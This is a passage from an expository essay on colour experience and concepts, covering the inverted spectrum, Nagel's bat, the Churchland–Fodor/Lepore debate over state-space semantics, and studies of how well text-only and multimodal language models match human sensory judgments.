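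Jonauskaite and colleagues conclude that what people learn about colours from their culture and language is enough to produce these associations. That seems right for common colours. However, the patches were the most typical examples of each colour, and the colour-blind men named them almost exactly as the other men did, so they could have responded to the name of each colour rather than its look. Colours that are harder to name, such as a dull mauve, would better test what seeing adds. The colour-blind men's answers for names and patches matched less closely than the other men's did, so the look of the colours probably had some effect.

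### What painters know about pink parties

In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues asked about colours that have no standard meaning, comparing people with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind people, painters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a text-only model now several generations old. Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) reports that more than 500 men with ordinary colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose, from a dozen colours, the best fit for each word on a list. The list included emotions, school subjects, the numbers from one to five, and invented words such as "smeex".

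For each word, between 20% and 40% of each group of men chose the same colour, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. The most common choice was blue for "math" and grey for the invented word "gricker". The colour-blind men's choices were very similar to the other men's. GPT-3.5 answered every question more than 100 times and was very consistent, but its choices often differed from people's. It also chose blue for "math", but usually chose green for "gricker". It did worse when asked for opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", whereas GPT-3.5 chose purple.

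Guilbeault describes people's agreement as a kind of synaesthesia. This uses the word loosely, because choosing blue for maths when a survey requires an answer differs from experiencing blue whenever one thinks of maths.

In an interview for AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), he also argues that colour-blind people can't be relying only on patterns in language, or their answers would have been closer to the model's than to other people's. But as he points out, colour-blind men have much else in common with other men, such as emotions, bodies and childhoods. Any of these could have made the two groups' answers similar. The results show that GPT-3.5 lacked something people have, but not that it was colour vision. Testing people blind from birth on the same questions would help to find out whether it was. GPT-4, a newer model, comes closer to human answers. In *Large Language Models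 Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues found that its ratings of how well 71 colours fitted various concepts correlated strongly with people's. But that version of GPT-4 had also learned from images, so its success doesn't show that text is enough.

The painters are more informative about experience, because they have the same kind of eyes as most other people but use colour much more. *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* (McNulty, 2025) describes a study in which all participants interpreted familiar phrases such as "on red alert" and new ones such as "it was a very pink party" and "the meeting made him burgundy", and explained their answers. It reports that painters were clearly better at interpreting the new phrases and were the most likely to explain them by what colours look like and how people experience them. Colour-blind people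 did about as well as people with ordinary colour vision, which the researchers had not expected.

So working with colour seems to have added something that seeing it did not. A painter has to notice how much a little blue changes a red and what a room looks like when everything in it is pink, and can use that experience to interpret a phrase with no agreed meaning. But people who enjoy thinking about colour may be more likely to become painters, and painters also spend more time talking about colour. A fairer test would teach some people to mix paints and others to write about paintings, then ask both groups to interpret the phrase about the burgundy meeting.

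### Could one person's red be another's green?

All these differences can be detected, if only in a laboratory. Locke imagined a difference that was supposed to be undetectable, in which a violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Many philosophers care about this case because of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it does. If two people could have swapped colour experiences while everything those experiences cause stayed the same, functionalism would leave out what colours look like.

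As the first section explained, rotating all the colours halfway round the colour circle would be detectable, because vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue. Exchanging red with green and leaving yellow and blue alone is more promising, but it has a problem too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna can tell apart 40 hues between blue and red (the purples) but only 25 between blue and green (the turquoises). Ben has Anna's experiences with red and green exchanged, so purples give him the experiences that turquoises give Anna. If he has only her 25 turquoise experiences, he will confuse some purples, and a colour test will reveal the difference. If he can tell all 40 purples apart, he must have turquoise-like experiences that Anna has never had, so his colour experiences aren't just hers rearranged.

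This argument rules out a perfect exchange, but Ben's experiences might still all be unlike Anna's and fit together in exactly the same uneven pattern. Comparing similarities could not then reveal the difference. Some philosophers reply that there would be no difference, because what it is like to see red consists entirely in how red resembles and differs from the other colours. Others think that an experience also has a quality of its own. Experiments on similarity can't settle this, since both sides expect the same results.

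A real swap might also arise in the eye. Martine Nida-Rümelin, who invented the story of Marianna, drew attention to a hypothesis that about 14 men in 10,000 have the pigments of their long-wave and medium-wave cones swapped. These men would pass the usual tests for colour blindness, and perhaps see red where others see green. However, as far as anyone knows, the two kinds of cone differ only in their pigment. Swapping the pigments would then turn each kind into the other, and the brain could not detect anything unusual.

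Even people with ordinary colour vision almost certainly see some colours slightly differently. When they pick out the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, their choices range in wavelength from about 490 to 520 nanometres or beyond. A light that looks pure green to one person therefore looks slightly blue to another, though both will probably call it green.

### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel asked how much anyone could learn about the experience of a creature with a very different sense. Bats find their way by the echoes of their own shrieks. A person can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in their mouth at dusk, but they learn from this only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does. Nagel thought that no amount of information about a bat's brain would let him know what it is like for the bat.

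Thomas Nagel thought the barrier to understanding another's experience could exist between people as well as between species. The experience of a person deaf and blind from birth might be almost as hard for him to understand as a bat's. He also suggested that anyone who knew what it was like to echolocate as blind people do might be able to imagine roughly what it was like to be a bat. A large gap would remain, because human echolocation gives far less detail than a bat's.

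Although he had little use for comparisons such as Locke's trumpet, Nagel thought that some features of experience, particularly its structure, could be described to those who have never had it. Yetter-Chappell develops this idea in *Low-Res Consciousness*. She agrees that studying a bat's body can't tell us what being a bat is like, but argues that we can work out which details an alien experience includes and which it leaves out. Dogs, for example, can tell where a smell is coming from by which nostril it reaches first, while people smell fresh bread without its seeming to be on the left or the right. A dog that could reason about smell might think that every smell must seem to be somewhere. It could still come to understand that human smell lacks directions, even if it could never imagine smelling that way.

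### What shared words hide

A colour-blind man can usually take part in a conversation about colour without anyone noticing. English has about a dozen common colour words, so two people can agree on most of what they call green while seeing many individual greens differently. *Plasticity in perception* notes that people who lack one kind of cone can name basic colours almost normally, perhaps by relying on brightness.

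People can also use words to make distinctions that they cannot see. In earlier studies that Jonauskaite and colleagues discuss, colour-blind people arranged colour names along three dimensions, from red to green, from blue to yellow and from dark to light. When they arranged actual patches, the red-to-green dimension disappeared. They had learned from other people that red and green are very different. Anyone who tested them only with words would have concluded that they saw colours much as other people do.

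Shared language can hide differences in the information people get from their senses, but only until someone asks about the right example. A card of coloured dots can reveal in a minute that a man is colour-blind, even if he hasn't noticed for thirty years. Differences in experience are harder to find, because people learn phrases such as "picture it" from others and apply them to whatever happens in their own minds. But language also helped to uncover aphantasia. Galton found it by asking people to describe their breakfast tables in detail, more than a century before tests that used striped patterns and pupil responses.

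## Whether networks with different inputs can share a concept: Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Two people with slightly different cone cells can still agree that grass is green. It is less obvious that two creatures with differently wired brains and completely different ways of taking in light could share the concept of green. Paul Churchland, a philosopher who based his theory of mind on neural networks, thought they could. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought his theory did not justify this claim, and the two sides argued about it from 1992 to 1999.

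### Concepts as positions

In a simple neural network, numbers enter at the input units, pass through a layer of hidden units and reach the output units, which give the network's answer. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units. Each hidden unit responds to an input with an activation, say between 0 and 1, so three hidden units give three numbers, which we can plot as a point inside a cube.

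In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland argued that nearby points in this space have similar meanings, so a concept is a position or region in it. Fodor and Lepore named this view state-space semantics. Their *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) discusses Churchland's example of a space for faces, in which each axis measures a feature such as nose width, and similar-looking faces lie close together. Churchland drew three axes but guessed that people use at least twenty.

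Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that the view would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after a related one.

But your concept of a dog and mine are in different heads, so they aren't in the same space. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore asked when two spaces count as the same. They answered that the axes must at least mean the same thing, so if one of your axes stands for nose width, one of mine must too. But Churchland's theory was supposed to explain when two people mean the same thing, and it couldn't be applied without first establishing that their axes mean the same thing. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again".

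Churchland could have answered Fodor and Lepore by saying that the senses fix the axes, so that each axis stands for something like the response of one kind of cone. They suspected that he secretly believed this. But creatures with different senses would then have different axes and so could share no concepts. We would also have to build every concept, even one like justice, out of sensations, as Hume thought. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, argues that this kind of empiricism is more workable than either side supposed, but that it creates further problems for Churchland.

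### Churchland's answer

In his 1998 reply, *Conceptual Similarity Across Sensory and Neural Diversity*, Churchland stopped using the axes to define what a point means. In the central passage, quoted by Shea (2003) in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, he says that a point's meaning depends on "its spatial position relative to all of the other contentful points" and on its causal relations to stable features of the world.

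Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each bracket gives the activations of a network's hidden units.

| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, two hidden units | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| Network B, three hidden units | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

In both networks, red is 0.3 from yellow and 0.6 from blue, and yellow is about 0.67 from blue. The three colours therefore form the same triangle, which lies in a two-dimensional space in A and is tilted in a three-dimensional space in B. If we compared the networks axis by axis, we would find nothing in common, because A's first unit responds only to yellow and none of B's units does that. Churchland made the same point about solids with any number of dimensions. Two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can contain the same shape, and we can compare the shapes without asking what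 the axes mean.

### 627 colour samples

Churchland also cited an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell of the University of California, San Diego, calling it a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. A database gave the light measured from each sample at 61 wavelengths. For their first experiment, they kept 12 of the 61 readings for each sample and encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species.

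| Encoding | What the network received | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The 12 readings, scaled to between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's place in the database, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. They used 523 of the samples for training and the other 104 to help decide when to stop. They then showed each network all the samples, recorded the activations of its hidden units, and measured the distance between every pair of samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. They measured the similarity of two networks by the correlation between their lists of distances, which stays the same if one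 network's whole arrangement is shifted, turned, reflected or enlarged. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) later proposed this comparison of distance tables, described in the first section, for comparing models with brains.

Networks trained on the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87. Networks trained on different encodings correlated at more than 0.8 if the encodings were real, binary or Gaussian. These networks correlated somewhat less with networks trained on the sequential encoding.

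The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using all 61 readings for the real encoding and a variation of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Within each encoding, those with 3 to 10 arranged the colours in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.934. The distances between hidden activations correlated with the distances between inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Networks with different numbers of neurons can therefore organise colours similarly. But when Laakso and Cottrell compared networks using the real encoding with those using the sequential one, the correlation was only about 0.3. They thought this was most likely because these networks had been trained less than those in the first experiment.

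### A different code or different information?

The real, binary and Gaussian encodings all represent the same 12 readings. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to look quite different, but the distances in the real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so it is not very surprising that networks trained on those two encodings agreed. The binary encoding is a better test because its distances correlated with the other two at only about 0.6, and training made the networks more similar than their inputs had been.

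The sequential encoding contains different information. It gives a sample's place in a database, which in itself contains no information about light. It helped only because someone had sorted the database by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on, so a network could learn roughly which positions held the reds. The encoding also misrepresents which samples are close together in the database. Samples 459 and 460 are neighbours, but their codes, (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), are far apart.

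So the weakest match came from the one comparison in which the networks had different information. Laakso and Cottrell may be right that the training was responsible, but they didn't test this by training these networks for longer.

Even if longer training had raised the correlation, this might have been only because the networks were taught the same labels. Suppose two networks learn their five labels so thoroughly that each puts all its reds at one point, all its yellows at another, and so on, with the five points equally far apart. The distances in one network will then correlate perfectly with those in the other, whatever their inputs were, because both represent only the labels. Neither would represent crimson as closer to purple than scarlet is. Some of the agreement that Laakso and Cottrell found must come from teaching every network the same five categories.

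The result is still informative, because species that agree about colour names might not have agreed in how they represent colours internally. Shea cites experiments by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task ended up with quite different arrangements. But the first result doesn't show whether networks would agree without common labels, a question researchers have since studied with much larger models of images and text.

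### The same network for colours and sounds

The real encoding gives a network 12 numbers between 0 and 1. If an engineer obtained exactly the same numbers from a microphone, as the loudness of 627 sounds in 12 bands of pitch, they could train a network to sort the sounds into five kinds. With the same starting weights, order of training and correct answers, this network would end up with the same connection weights as the colour network. The two would correlate at 1, but one would be sorting colours and the other sounds.

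As with the table of villages in the first section, a matching arrangement is not enough for a shared concept. Churchland's formula allows for this because it also includes causal relations to the world, which would differ between the two networks. But Fodor and Lepore thought this concession made the rest of his theory unnecessary. If a representation of red is about red because red things cause it, a representation of dogs could be about dogs because dogs cause it. We would not need its position among other concepts to explain what it is about.

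That is a good objection if position and causes are meant to explain the same thing, but they needn't be. Causes could determine what a concept refers to, while its position describes how the thinker relates it to other concepts. Two people could both have a concept that refers to dogs, but one might place dogs closer to wolves and the other closer to cats, which would affect what each inferred about dogs.

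Shea proposes that clusters carry meaning, while distances show which points form a cluster. A cluster's meaning depends on which property its samples share, and on whether that property helps to explain how the network gets its answers right. It does not depend on the distances between clusters. Two networks could therefore share the concepts of red and blue if each had a cluster for each colour, even if they put those clusters different distances apart and the correlation between the networks was low.

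On this view, a high correlation is strong evidence of shared content only if the networks learned to give the same answers to the same samples, a restriction that Laakso and Cottrell also accepted. This rules out the microphone, but the sequential network is a harder case. The samples in its red cluster are all red, but they also all come from the first 115 places in the database. If someone painted sample 50 green and kept it in the same place, the network would still classify it as red. One could say that the network had made a mistake about the sample's colour, or that it had never represented colour at all.

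### Rocks that are livelier than turtles

In their 1999 reply, Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of answering the wrong question. They had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, but he had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. They thought this was more like explaining how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. An axis of the activation space in Laakso and Cottrell's networks measures how active a unit is, whereas an axis in a space of meanings stands for a property that the thinker attributes to things. Nobody had shown that the two kinds of space correspond.

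They illustrated the difference with rocks. Suppose I place rocks on only three axes, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. You agree with me on all three, but you also have an axis for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock are hardly similar.

This example refutes the claim that two people share a concept whenever one person's space fits inside the other's. Fodor and Lepore read Churchland's remarks about shapes in larger spaces as committing him to that claim. The example doesn't refute Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which correlates the distances in one person's whole space with those in the other's. Your belief about rocks would move them closer to animals and further from bricks in your space, which would lower the correlation between your distances and mine. By that measure our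 concepts would differ, as Fodor and Lepore say they do.

Shea thinks that Fodor and Lepore wrongly assumed that every extra hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning. The networks with 3 to 10 hidden units are good evidence against that assumption. But Fodor and Lepore also insisted that neurons and meanings are different things, and their question about beliefs doesn't depend on how many neurons anyone has. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same labels for the same samples, so their outputs never differed in any important way. According to Shea, Francisco Calvo Garzón objected in 2003 that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange them differently. People also learn from different samples, since no two people have met exactly the same dogs.

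Fodor and Lepore also compare a person who knows that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara with a person who has never heard of Guadalajara. Most of us would say that both have the concept of Nebraska. A correlation can measure how far two people's concepts differ overall, but it doesn't establish how large a difference is too large for them to share a concept.

### Whether similar is good enough

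Fodor and Lepore also argued that even a perfect measure of similarity would be no use in a theory of meaning. If "dead" covered conditions similar to being dead, it would cover a deathbed coma, and "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still breathing. Zircons are very like diamonds, but Marilyn Monroe thought that diamonds, not zircons, were a girl's best friend, so we can't explain what people do if we treat their similar thoughts as interchangeable.

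The first example is a problem only for someone who uses similarity to explain what words refer to. Churchland could say that "dead" refers to exactly the same condition for everyone because of the word's causal relations to the world, and use similarity to compare how people think about death. The second example compares two concepts in one person's mind. To share Monroe's concept of a diamond, you need a concept that matches hers better than your other concepts do. Your concept of a zircon may come close, but your concept of a diamond should come closer.

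Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, say that two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their respective systems. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile matches Joan's better. Correspondence is usually all or nothing, whereas similarity comes in degrees, so correspondence is closer to what we mean when we say that two people have the same concept.

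Laakso and Cottrell were also answering a dilemma of Fodor's. Suppose we measure how similar two people's concepts of George Washington are by counting the beliefs about him that they share. If the shared beliefs are the same, we have assumed the sameness of content we were trying to do without. If they are only similar, we still have to explain what makes them similar. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by comparing distances between points in each network instead of counting shared beliefs. They still needed to know which point in one network went with which point in another, but they could pair the points produced by the same sample.

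Goldstone and Rogosky showed that even that is sometimes unnecessary, using a program for unsupervised matching. They scattered points, standing for concepts, at random on a plane, made a copy with every point moved slightly, and had the program pair the originals with the copies. When the typical movement was 0.3%, it paired every point correctly less than half the time for systems of three points, 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each point could be identified by its relations to more points. The program could also find a pattern of three points hidden among seven, so two people wouldn't need the same number of concepts for theirs to be matched.

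The two systems had to be very alike, though. When the movement doubled to 0.6%, the program found all fifteen pairs only 17% of the time. People's concepts surely differ by more than that, and so did Laakso and Cottrell's real and sequential networks. Goldstone and Rogosky also say that their program can be used to show that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, but not that either concept has anything to do with mushrooms.

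Information from outside the two systems made the matching much more accurate. With the larger movement and fifteen points, the program got an average of 31% of the pairs right. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it a strong hint about one correct pair. Help with that pair alone could have raised the average to about 36% at most, but the average rose far higher because each correct match helped the program to place the other points. Two people who can point to the same mushroom have this kind of hint.

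## What text-only models recover of colour, sound and touch

A text-only model has no mushroom to point to. It has processed more writing about mushrooms, sunsets and cellos than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has never received a picture or a sound. People born blind also learn about colour from language, but they can feel sunlight and handle fruit, so it is hard to tell how much of what they know comes from words. A text-only model has almost no other source. (Companies do adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, which may pass on a little of what those people have seen and heard.)

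Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants left only a huge archive of text. How much could the explorers work out about what the inhabitants saw and heard?

The leading AI systems are no longer a good test of what a model can learn from text alone, because they now take in images and often sound. Most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models. BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 learned only from text. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also learned from images, though researchers often test them only with words.

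Text also contains information about colour that is closer to measurement than to description, and Locke's blind man had no such information. Web pages specify colours with hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should produce. The code #FF0000, for example, means full red and no green or blue. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that these codes appear in the same files as ordinary sentences, so a model can learn which codes tend to appear near "strawberry".

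### Colour words in 2021

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with LAB, the standard colour space from the first section. They used a survey in which 51 people each named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the LAB positions of the chips people gave that name.

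To get a model's embedding of a colour word, they put the word into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting embeddings. They chose objects that come in many colours, so that the object would not reveal the colour. They then made tables of the similarities between colours in the model and in LAB, and compared the tables using Kendall's rank correlation. This takes two pairs of colours at a time and checks whether the tables agree on which pair is more alike. The score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. BERT's best score with these sentences was 0.24, which means it agreed with LAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

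The match was weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was probably not luck. Much of the match came from broad groups of colours. BERT put violet near purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but it did not reliably order the colours within a group correctly. Warm colours such as red and orange fitted better than cool ones. FastText, an older kind of embedding, scored 0.23, so BERT's more elaborate training added very little on this measure.

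The researchers also fitted a formula that predicted a chip's LAB position from the embeddings of its names, and tested it on chips they had held back. The models did much better on this test, explaining about three quarters of the variation after a correction for chance. But a held-back chip usually shares its name with chips used to fit the formula, so a formula could do well just by learning roughly where the chips people call green lie. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored almost as high. I therefore put more weight on the similarity tables. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, note that later work found similar results in other language models.

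### Pitch, taste and the sound of a cello

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two things would seem to people. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. Four of the paper's six "modalities" are aspects of sound, and none is touch or smell.

| What people compared | Items | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
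| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The first three are easy to specify with numbers. Loudness is hardly a test, since a model can come close to the human ratings by subtracting one decibel value from another. There is no standard number for how a cello sounds, and the models did worst on instruments. The consonant score is better than it looks, because two halves of the human raters agreed at only 0.46.

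Similarity in pitch, unlike loudness, depends on more than distance along the scale. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, although the notes in between are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave. The researchers had collected the listeners' pitch ratings themselves, so the models could not have memorised them. But the models could have learned about octaves from books on music theory, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings.

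If learning from images had helped GPT-4, we would expect it to improve most on colour. Its correlation was higher than the average of the two text-only models by 0.15 for colour, but by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better simply because it had learned from richer text.

### Matching 93 colours without their names

The first section used the 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, by Kawakita and others, to explain how a high correlation can hide a poor match. In that study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged each group's ratings into one table of distances. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the colours' hex codes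 and asked for ratings on the same scale, five times for each pair. They also calculated distances in two colour spaces, LAB and RGB (the one hex codes use), then rescaled all the tables to run from 0 to 1.

To match people's colours with a model's, the method looks for the assignment Γ that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l)

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D(i, j) is the distance between colours i and j in people's ratings, and D′(k, l) is the distance between colours k and l in the model's. Γ(i, k) is how much of colour i the method assigns to colour k. If the method assigns every colour entirely to one partner, the total is essentially the sum of squared differences from the four-colour example in the first section.

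There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours, too many to try them all, so the method uses partial assignments, which let it improve a match gradually. It can still get stuck on a match that no small change improves, so the researchers ran it 500 times from random starting points, with an extra term that makes the search easier, and kept the result with the smallest total. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count how many colours had been assigned mainly to themselves.

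| Compared with people with typical vision | Learned from images? | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | Not a trained model | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | Not a trained model | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The result for text alone is therefore 11 colours out of 93, where guessing would get about one. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, it mostly matched a colour to one of its neighbours. GPT-4 got 85 right, but it was a newer and more capable model, so we can't credit the difference to images. A version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures had a slightly lower matching rate when shown colour patches than when given the codes.

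Colour-blind people's ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision for only 7.5% of colours, and GPT-4's for 1.1%. By this measure, GPT-4 was far closer to people with typical colour vision than colour-blind people were. Colour-blind people rated the colours as they saw them, while GPT-4 had learned from what the majority say about colour.

LAB's failure is surprising because it is meant to represent how different two colours look to people. It can be partly explained by the fact that most of the 4,278 pairs consist of quite different colours. Any sensible colour space puts a red further from a green than from another red, and this alone contributes a lot to a high correlation. Matching is harder because it requires distinguishing similar reds by small differences in their distances to all the other colours, and moderate errors in those distances are enough to mix them up.

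The two measures also treat the size of a distance differently. Suppose people rate three pairs of colours 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and a colour space puts them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect, but the matching method penalises the differences between 0.3 and 0.1 and between 0.8 and 0.4. This may matter for colour because, once two colours look completely different, increasing the difference hardly changes people's ratings. Abdou and colleagues built that assumption into their own measure of similarity. GPT-4 may have imitated how people use a rating scale, which a formula for colour distance isn't designed to do. But GPT-3.5 received the same instructions and did far worse, so such imitation can't fully explain GPT-4's result.

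### Flowers, lemons and 4,442 words

Colours and tones are a small part of what people know through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 English words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant or exciting they are, how big the thing is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body.

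The researchers gave the same instructions, with one change, to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned from text alone, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. When they asked how much the model experienced a flower by smelling, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings do.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no sign that the model did worse than people did.

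| Kind of feature | Features | No worse than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of imagining and similar | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movements | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on senses and movements, so neither text-only model had any. Xu and colleagues also compared similarity structures, checking for example whether a model's sensory ratings put "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For Google's two models, agreement with people was more than 0.2 lower on both senses and movements than on the other features. For OpenAI's two models, it was about 0.2 lower on movements but only about 0.02 lower on senses, so the gap between sensory and other knowledge depends a good deal on the model and the measure. Movements may be hardest because people seldom write about which parts of their body they use, or because this knowledge depends more on having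 a body.

To test whether training on images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings of each feature followed their ratings for vision. Ease of imagining was closely related to vision (0.69), while taste was unrelated (0.01). GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on features that were more closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across features. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. They conclude that training on images probably helped, but acknowledge that the companies disclose too little about their models to isolate its effect.

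Some of their other results make me doubt that images were the main cause. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of the agreement between two people, in units of the spread of the scores. For vision, GPT-3.5 fell short by 1.44 and GPT-4 slightly exceeded the agreement between two people. For taste, GPT-3.5 fell short by 2.79 and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Taste improved more than vision, even though a picture of a lemon doesn't show that it is sour. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

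A poor rating may not mean that a model lacks the information. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), people rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, while Google's small model Gemma 2 gave it 0.01 and GPT-4o gave it 4.49. A model trained on recipes has surely learned that lemons have a taste, so Gemma 2 probably failed to turn what it had learned into a number. In that study too, models that take images were no better than text-only models at rating words for vision. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) makes the general point that weak sensory representations in one test don't rule out better ones.

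### How much do pictures add?

A cleaner test compares a text-only model with a version of the same model further trained on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included six such pairs among 30 models.

The first task used 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checked whether a model's embedding of "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". The models with vision did no better overall than their text-only counterparts. Text-only BERT scored highest, at 72%, while VisualBERT, which adds images to BERT, scored 64%. This is a slightly odd test of sensory knowledge, though. "Small" and "big" appear in much the same sentences, so an embedding can put them close together even if the model distinguishes them when it answers a question.

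The second task avoids that problem by asking 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Adding images raised the score in all four pairs tested, but by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for a small group of graduate students.

The shortfall was almost entirely in the visual questions. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%. Qwen2-72B, a text-only model, scored 86%. The hardest visual questions involved mentally turning or folding something, for example to say which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. The models seem to have had trouble with spatial reasoning, though several generations of models have appeared since. The tested models' answers about rough fruit suggest that text contains much of what people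 know by touch, or at least much of what multiple-choice questions can test.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a clearer benefit from vision when they asked how well 71 colours went with words such as "apple" and "justice". Answers from the text-only version of a small model, Qwen-3, correlated with people's at just under 0.4, and answers from the version with vision at 0.5. But the version with vision also saw a patch of the colour during the test, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from learning from pictures and how much from seeing the colour.

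What a model learns from text can also help it use a sense added later. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often did badly on written questions about pitch, loudness and which things make which sounds. But *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only models that do better on such questions also tend to do better once they are extended to take in audio. Some of what they learned about sound from text seems to carry over, although models that are better in general might do well on both.

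Some apparent gaps in sensory knowledge are gaps in information about spelling. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, gave models 50 examples of two groups of phrases and asked which group a new phrase belonged to. In one task, a phrase in the first group always had a capital letter in an odd place, and in another its words rhymed. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing gets 50%. Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary in her black-and-white room. However, language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, with each chunk replaced by a number, so they don't have direct access to the individual letters. The models were therefore missing information, whereas Mary had all the information and lacked an experience. GPT-4o did much better, for reasons that Lee and Lim could not explain.

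### Telling a model that it is colour-blind

Researchers can now also test whether a description changes how a model responds to a picture. Designers would like to test products on models that simulate people with poor eyesight or hearing. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tried this with recent versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-6, all of which take images.

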